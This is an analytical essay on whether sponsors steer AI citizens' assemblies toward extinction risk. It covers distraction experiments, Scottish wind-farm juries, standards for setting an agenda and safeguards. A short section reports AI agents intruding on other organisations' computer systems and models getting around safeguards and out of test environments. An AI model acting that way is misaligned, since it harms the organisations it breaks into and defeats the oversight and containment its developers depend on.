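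In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which supports the critics. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect did not reappear in the third, larger experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a drop of 0.42 would probably have been detected. The third experiment was a close but not exact repetition of the second, because it had no British participants and people in it rated every statement instead of one of each type.

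Participants could also rate everything as serious. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings, which force people to choose, and asked about a petition for responsible AI, but their short article concentrates on the ratings and gives no figures for the rankings or the petition. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker experience than spending four days in an assembly, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

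No replication or contrary experiment from 2025 or 2026 is known. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for the effect on individuals. It treats the wider question as contested and contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

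### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction, including the ethics researchers who criticised the 2023 pause letter, usually mean that it does more than change individual opinions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gathers versions of this complaint from editorials, blogs and interviews and turns them into an argument with two premises.

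1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. Hype and investment in AI increase; technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation; AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

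If both premises are true, talk of extinction does distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. For each effect, they ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and they normally played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues point out that companies respond to present scandals because their brands depend on it. For example, Google took a Gemini image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. They also cite Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a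 bill about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not that they received as much attention as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's veto is also a weak example because legislators and their staff had already spent time on the catastrophic-risk bill, and critics could count that time as lost. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is assessing an argument that critics make against his own employer.

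*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, gives the opposite account. Kayser-Bril (2026) reports that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of an open letter on extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril also uses the comparison with tobacco but draws a different lesson: cigarette companies asked for more evidence of harm, while AI companies found it more useful to talk about a harm that had not happened.

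Official language did change, and the experiments on individuals don't measure that change. But the order of events is poor evidence that fear of extinction weakened the law. European governments also wanted to attract AI investment, and industry lobbyists had other arguments. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, though Kayser-Bril presents it as a move by executives.

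Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not test any of the four effects in the first premise, because people's ratings of headlines on a website do not measure effects on investment, executives or legislation. They are relevant to the second premise, which assumes that attention to one danger is taken from another. That assumption looks wrong for individual concern but may be right for institutions, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a laboratory worried about present harms might focus on removing bias from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that work ineffective.

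Their reconstruction also leaves out grants and jobs, which are the ethics researchers' main grievance, and the limited time in a public deliberation. If a four-day jury spends an afternoon on runaway AI, it has less time for welfare algorithms. Its final report might then contain no recommendation on welfare algorithms, even if every juror is still as worried about them as before.

### How information moves jurors

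Nobody has measured whether briefings about AI catastrophe change what people conclude, but there is research on other subjects. In 2013 and 2014 researchers held three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland. They held them in Coldstream, which had no wind farm nearby; Helensburgh, where one had been proposed; and Aberfeldy, which was already near a large one. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) tracked the 47 jurors' opinions in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*.

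Each jury met on two Saturdays. On the first, jurors questioned five expert witnesses. One gave an overview of energy and climate change, two argued for and against wind power, and two argued for and against onshore wind farms. A board that included supporters and opponents oversaw the project. After a break of two or three weeks, the jurors returned to deliberate and agree on principles. They filled in questionnaires at the start, after the witnesses, after the break and at the end. The scale for opinions on wind power ran from −12 (most hostile) to +12 (most favourable).

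| Jury | Start | After the witnesses | After the break | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 jurors) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (14 jurors) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (18 jurors) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| All 47 | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |

Across the three juries, opinion fell by 3.11 points on the day of the witnesses and by only 0.81 points on the day of deliberation. Two other scales, on local wind farms and on planning, showed the same pattern. An organiser who wanted to steer a jury would therefore have good reason to focus on the witnesses and reading matter. But the Scottish organisers took care to balance theirs, and opinion still shifted a lot, so a large shift after a briefing doesn't prove the briefing was slanted.

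The juries also reacted differently to nearly the same programme. Helensburgh's jurors moved seven points on the first day and Aberfeldy's about one. Coldstream unavoidably had two different witnesses, but Thompson and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to local circumstances and to who was in the room. Several recruits with moderate views had failed to turn up in Helensburgh, and one juror who favoured wind farms felt like "the only one". The statistics are fragile because the juries were so small. When Thompson and colleagues analysed all three together and allowed for similarities within each town, the first-day fall was only marginally significant.

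Earlier research mostly supports the view that information is important. In a 12-person jury in Queensland, opinions changed far more before the formal discussion than during it, and the information stage also had the most influence on members of Canadian citizens' assemblies. Research on deliberative polls has found that people who arrive knowing the least change their minds the most, as the newcomers did at Harvard.

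*Does talking matter?*, however, describes an Irish citizens' assembly whose organisers gave another group the same information without the deliberation. According to Thompson and colleagues, that group changed its opinions less than the assembly members did. The effects of information and discussion are hard to separate, since Scottish jurors discussed the evidence among themselves while preparing questions for the witnesses. They also knew they would have to defend their views later, which may have made them listen more carefully.

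Discussion among members matters too. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberative polls, support that participants voiced during discussion predicted how their group's opinion later shifted. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. A slanted briefing could therefore gain influence if it gave all the well-supported arguments to one side. A juror with a good case about discrimination could also counter a briefing that ignored it.

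### The missing experiment

The decisive test would be to hold the same deliberation on AI many times, randomly assigning each session either catastrophe-led or balanced materials. Nobody is known to have done this. Hoes and Gilardi assigned materials at random, but their participants did not deliberate. The Harvard event had neither random assignment nor a comparison group. The Scottish researchers held real juries, but on a different subject, and gave them all much the same evidence.

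Researchers could feasibly test whether hearing about extinction changes what people conclude. Esterling and colleagues, whose work Thompson and colleagues review, randomly assigned 2,793 Americans to small discussion tables at 19 town hall meetings. For AI, researchers could recruit people at random, give every group the same question, facilitator instructions and number of hours, and vary only the briefing and the witnesses. Additional groups could receive material that focused on present harms, to show whether emphasizing any one danger leads people to neglect the others.

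One jury of each kind would not be enough. Helensburgh and Aberfeldy started less than four points apart and finished more than ten points apart after almost identical programmes. If Helensburgh had received a different briefing, a critic would have blamed the briefing for the whole gap. Members of a group also influence one another, so 40 people in one room give much less independent evidence than 40 people answering a survey alone. A convincing experiment would need dozens of small groups, which would be expensive in person but much cheaper online.

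The researchers would also have to measure priorities separately from worry. They could ask each member to divide 100 points, or an imaginary public budget, among extinction, discrimination, fraud, lost work and other problems. They could also count how many of each group's recommendations dealt with each problem. A second questionnaire some months later would show whether any difference lasted after members had gone home and heard from other people.

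## When is it fair to put catastrophic risk on the agenda?

Researchers would have to decide what balance means before they could compare a catastrophe-led jury with a balanced one. Critics who allege steering must also define it. An organiser might defend an agenda by saying that it matches the public's existing worries, reflects disagreements among experts, or lets participants change it, but these standards often conflict.

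### Three standards for an agenda

Public support for slowing AI down does not necessarily justify a session on extinction, since people may want a slowdown because of their jobs or their children. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Those results would justify a session on the speed of development. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards, but some respondents could have been worried about their electricity bills. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), which introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, notes that polls offer only broad indicators of how the public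 might judge different proposals.

If public worry determines the agenda, a sponsor could also create the worry it cites. It could pay for frightening videos, then commission a poll and use the result to justify putting extinction at the top of a jury's programme. This approach also neglects harms that fall on few people. If faulty software wrongly cuts off benefits for one family in a thousand, the other 999 have little reason to mention it to a pollster.

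An agenda based on expert disagreement would present jurors with disputes that specialists have not settled, with a speaker for each serious position. Catastrophic risk qualifies because AI researchers disagree about it, but somebody has to choose the experts. Critics of the AI Impacts survey complained that it left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* criticises an expert letter on AI because most of its signatories belonged to American and European institutions. A panel of those signatories might disagree on many other questions but still agree on whose problems should come first.

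Disagreement is also a poor measure of importance. Few experts doubt that criminals use AI for fraud, so a jury devoted to open disputes might skip fraud, even though jurors could have useful views on who should compensate the victims.

If participants can change the agenda, nobody has to trust a sponsor to judge its own fairness. Taiwan's 2024 assembly partly allowed this, since the government chose the subject but the public supplied the ideas. According to Tang, the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what people should do about fraudulent online advertisements, many of them deepfakes, and then chose 447 people to deliberate at 44 virtual tables. An idea advanced only if everyone at the table could live with it, which Tang says stopped the most drastic proposals. Such a rule would probably stop a proposal to ban superintelligence, and might also stop one to ban facial recognition.

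Suppose a foundation pays for an assembly of 100 people that meets for 20 hours. A poll finds that 40 per cent of the public worry most about jobs, 30 per cent about fraud, 20 per cent about losing control of AI and 10 per cent about discrimination. The organisers divide the time in the same proportions, giving jobs eight hours, fraud six, losing control four and discrimination two. But every speaker in the four hours on losing control thinks disaster is likely, so the assembly fails the standard of expert disagreement. It also fails the participants' standard, because members who want a third hour on discrimination cannot have one.

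Now suppose the organisers invite a sceptic and let members vote on the timetable on the first morning. The members give 15 hours to jobs, five to fraud and none to anything else. The assembly meets the participants' standard, but its timetable no longer matches the poll, and the experts who disagree about catastrophe never get to speak.

The participants' standard gives the best protection against a sponsor's influence, but members need to hear enough before they vote to know what they would be giving up. A short opening session with experts who disagree would help. Polls are more useful as a check, and an organiser who ignores something that most people worry about should at least have to explain why.

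### Leaving a risk out

Organisers also control the agenda when they leave catastrophic risk off it. The Swiss assembly had no recorded session on losing control of AI, although most of the people who answered its recruitment questionnaire were worried about that. If an agenda should reflect what the public worries about, this omission is as much a fault as a briefing film devoted almost entirely to runaway AI.

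If assemblies never discuss how fast companies should develop AI, executives and officials will keep deciding this without them. Austin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right, but how much harm to accept for a benefit is a question of values, and a chief executive has no special authority to answer it.

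In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to questions of this kind. They could also set limits on emergency powers in advance and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. But Xiyue would not ask an assembly to diagnose a technical failure or manage a live emergency, because it would be too slow, its members would lack specialised knowledge, and some of the information they needed might be dangerous to share.

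It may be fairer to ask jurors what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable and who should bear the burden of proof. They can answer those questions, but are poorly placed to judge whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Somebody would still have to brief them on the estimates, and a sponsor who controlled that briefing could influence their answers.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

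The September 2026 proposal *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) offers a practical test of these standards. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale who helps design citizens' assemblies, and Tang is Taiwan's former digital minister. They call for a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both national governments and the laboratories that build frontier AI, the most capable systems.

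On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to be improved more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, similar to the access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the US government to support an international slowdown.

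Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still cannot simply agree to slow down because each fears its rivals. The American and Chinese governments also fear each other, and American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding regulation.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. The stag stands for frontier AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one laboratory or country could gain by racing ahead alone.

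The table uses invented numbers to show what the argument depends on. It gives the value of each outcome to one laboratory, first if racing is harmless and then if racing has a 40 per cent chance of ruining everybody, with ruin valued at zero.

| Outcome | Racing is harmless | Racing has a 40% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Both laboratories slow down | 4 | 4 |
| It races and its rival slows down | 5 | 3 |
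| Both race | 3 | 1.8 |
| It slows down and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

If racing is harmless, the laboratory does better by racing, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if its rival slows down and 3 rather than 0 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side can rely on a promise to slow down unless somebody can enforce it. If racing carries a 40 per cent chance of ruin, a shared slowdown is worth 4 and a lead is worth only 3. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1.8(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better if *p* is above about 64 per cent. Anything that makes a laboratory more confident that its rival will slow down can therefore end the race without force.

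According to Landemore and Tang, that trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators could provide some of the verification. But a laboratory that hires its own evaluators and sets the risk thresholds they apply cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. That is the reason to demand an assembly independent of both.

### Objections and possible replies

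The most serious objection is that the question presupposes the danger. In the example, the race is a stag hunt only if racing has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending in ruin. Below that, a laboratory gains more from a lead than from a shared slowdown, so the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma again. In the summary above the essay, frontier AI is "dangerously powerful" and the assembly is something that could slow it. A member who thinks AI should develop faster would be voting against the purpose of the meeting, and so, in a way, would a member who thinks the pace matters less than who owns the technology.

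Landemore and Tang could answer that the premise came from the heads of the laboratories, who had just described the pace as a problem, and not from an advocacy charity. They could also say that the danger need not be extinction. In the *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) on SayIt, an online archive of public speeches, Tang says that any irreversible damage would be very bad "whether or not it causes extinction". Tang also wants tools such as translation software to keep accelerating, and would move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. An assembly could then recommend different speeds for different kinds of AI.

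These would be good replies, but they do not let members reject the premise. A better question might be "Should anything limit how fast companies develop frontier AI, and if so, who should decide?", because members could answer no.

In August, Landemore had proposed much more open questions in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, asking people what, "if anything", they wanted AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. She called "doomism" a terrible organising principle, though she also wanted world leaders to protect people from the risk of extinction. A critic could ask why a question about pace replaced these open questions the following month. One possible answer is that Amodei's statement created an opportunity that might not last, and that an assembly with a concrete decision to make is harder to ignore.

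Tang has defended this kind of narrowing before. In a conversation recorded by SayIt (2025), Polly Curtis suggested that organisers cannot manufacture urgency. Tang replied that they could highlight the most urgent aspect of a subject, and gave AI governance as an example. That is sensible advice for getting people to turn up, but it gives control of the agenda to whoever decides which aspect is most urgent.

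Critics of safety-aligned funders will also notice that Tang is a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, which has received money from Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The essay discloses Tang's position, and there is no public evidence that either donor funded or influenced the proposal. Tang's other work fits poorly with the accusation of steering the public toward extinction scenarios. In a July 2026 talk published by SayIt (2026), Tang criticised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that did much to spread the fear of runaway AI, and said that the major laboratories still followed its "old playbook". The AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on present harms, published a sympathetic interview with Tang about democratising AI.

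A more practical weakness is that a body independent of laboratories and governments can still depend on donors. Landemore's August plan gave the United Nations the job of convening a final global assembly. But Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reports that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the panel had assessed. An assembly's founders would need to publish who pays for its staff, advisers and evaluators, as well as for the meeting itself.

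It is also unclear whether governments would trust the assembly. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the poll David Sacks cited, Chinese respondents were far more optimistic about AI than Americans. An assembly that represented the whole world might be less worried about AI than an American one, and might disappoint anyone who supported it in the hope of a slowdown. That is a point in its favour, because a sponsor could not be sure of the result.

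### Is the danger still "speculative"?

Most of the accusations against safety-aligned sponsors emerged around 2023, when critics dismissed the risks in the pause letter as speculative. "Speculative" can mean that nothing like it has happened before, that the danger depends on technology nobody has built, or that nobody can measure how likely it is.

The objection about missing technology has become much weaker. Hendrix writes that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Landemore and Tang add that models have begun to find ways around safeguards and out of test environments. Axios later reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, some of which had been hard to contain or control in tests.

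These warnings are harder to blame on a few donors, because they come from people who build the systems and can see the test results. They are also harder to dismiss as marketing, since a company earns little from a model it is afraid to release. Executives' statements deserve more suspicion than their employees' fears, because a laboratory that is ahead could benefit from a slowdown that also held back its competitors.

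The other two meanings still apply. Human extinction caused by AI would be unprecedented, so no one can calculate its probability from past cases. A break-in at another company's website is evidence that AI agents can get out of control, but it is far less serious than extinction. "Unsafe to release" may refer to cyberattacks, and Axios found that some insiders thought the problem was fixable.

But some claims about present harms are also forecasts. A translator who has lost her clients has already been harmed, but mass unemployment is a prediction, and a jury that hears about it should also hear how uncertain it is. The intrusions by AI agents belong in both debates, because they have already affected real organisations and are the kind of event that safety researchers expected to see before more serious losses of control. An assembly could discuss who should be liable for them without first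 deciding whether AI might end the world.

Many critics can accept all of this and still give present harms priority. A person wrongly refused benefits needs help now, and lawmakers already know several ways to provide it, such as a right of appeal. Research on controlling a future system may fail or address the wrong danger. AlgorithmWatch objects that focusing on extinction hides disputes over who gains and loses from AI, and this objection does not depend on extinction being impossible. Critics can also cite the laboratories' admissions that they struggle to control their models as a strong reason for regulators to inspect those laboratories today.

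The 2023 charge that sponsors were distracting the public with science fiction is therefore less convincing now, though the dispute about priorities remains. If even employees of AI laboratories are frightened, a sponsor has a good case for including catastrophe in an assembly's programme, but it still has to justify spending most of the assembly's time on it.

### Safeguards and their limits

Sponsors could pay into a common fund so that no single donor chose the topic. A fund that included technology companies, civil rights foundations and safety-aligned philanthropies would be more credible than one whose donors already agreed with each other. Its managers could also hide the donors' names from the organisers. But this works badly when there are few donors, because an organiser who applies for money to study AI catastrophe can guess who might have supplied it. The managers would also gain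 the power over the topic that the donors had given up.

An oversight board drawn from opposed camps could approve the question, briefings and speakers. The Scottish wind farm juries had a board of supporters and opponents. A board for AI would need at least three camps, because ethics researchers, safety researchers and opponents of regulation disagree on different points, and each camp might concede an issue that matters to someone who isn't on the board. For instance, safety researchers and industry representatives could agree to leave out copyright if no artist had a seat.

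As a minister, Tang tried to manage a similar problem personally. Across roughly 100 debates, Tang tried to stand midway between the government and social movements, and moved closer to whichever side seemed weaker. This depends heavily on one person's judgement of where the middle is. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) suggests a more formal arrangement for a global assembly. The UN would commission the assembly, separate groups of stakeholders would design it, and former members would join its governing body.

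Organisers can publish every briefing, seed statement and list of invited speakers before the first session, while there is still time to correct a slant. If they publish only afterwards, critics can prove there was a slant, but participants will already have been exposed to it. Publishing also does not stop a biased sponsor who does not mind criticism. In a wiki-survey, organisers could take a more useful step with little extra effort by randomly assigning participants different sets of seed statements and reporting whether the results differed. None of the known alignment assemblies did this.

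The most direct safeguard is to let participants set the agenda. This could begin online. In a conversation with OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang proposed that the public use Polis to decide what a later assembly should discuss. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public participation in international AI governance, is designing a toolkit for community assemblies that would help shape priorities. Its supporters include Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Letting participants set the agenda achieves little if the sponsor can ignore the result. Tang argues that organisers should commit in advance to telling people how their input will be used and whom it will affect.

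The Democracy Levels framework in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks processes by how much decision-making power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed over to participants.

| Level | Effect of the participants' decision | Who controls the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is no public process | The authority |
| 1 | It informs the authority | The authority chooses the remit and the timing |
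| 2 | It takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set in advance | The authority still starts the process |
| 3 | It is binding | The authority still starts the process |
| 4 | It is binding | A condition agreed in advance starts the process, within a fixed domain |
| 5 | It is binding | Democratic bodies decide when and how to hold processes |

As the levels rise, participants gain the power to decide the answer well before they gain any power to choose the question. At level 3, a sponsor could ask a loaded question and bind everybody to the result, which would be worse than a loaded consultation that the authority could ignore. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels is risky if participants are poorly informed or the process is easy to manipulate. The early alignment assemblies were mostly at level 1, although Anthropic later used one clause from its public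 constitution to train a model it released.

Level 4 would address the choice of when to consult the public, a form of agenda control that the other safeguards miss. A jury on AI that met in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation would probably have been more frightened than one that met in June. If a company had promised to hold an assembly before every major release, no sponsor could wait for a scare. But somebody would still have to write the rule and decide which subjects it covered. Ovadya works for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which Tallinn supports, and two of the co-authors worked for Meta, so sponsors with an interest in AI had some part in the framework.

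Even a well-protected assembly of randomly selected people disbands when it finishes, and the sponsor moves on to its next project. A trade union or a tenants' group can come back the next year to complain that the organisers ignored it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to publics that last.
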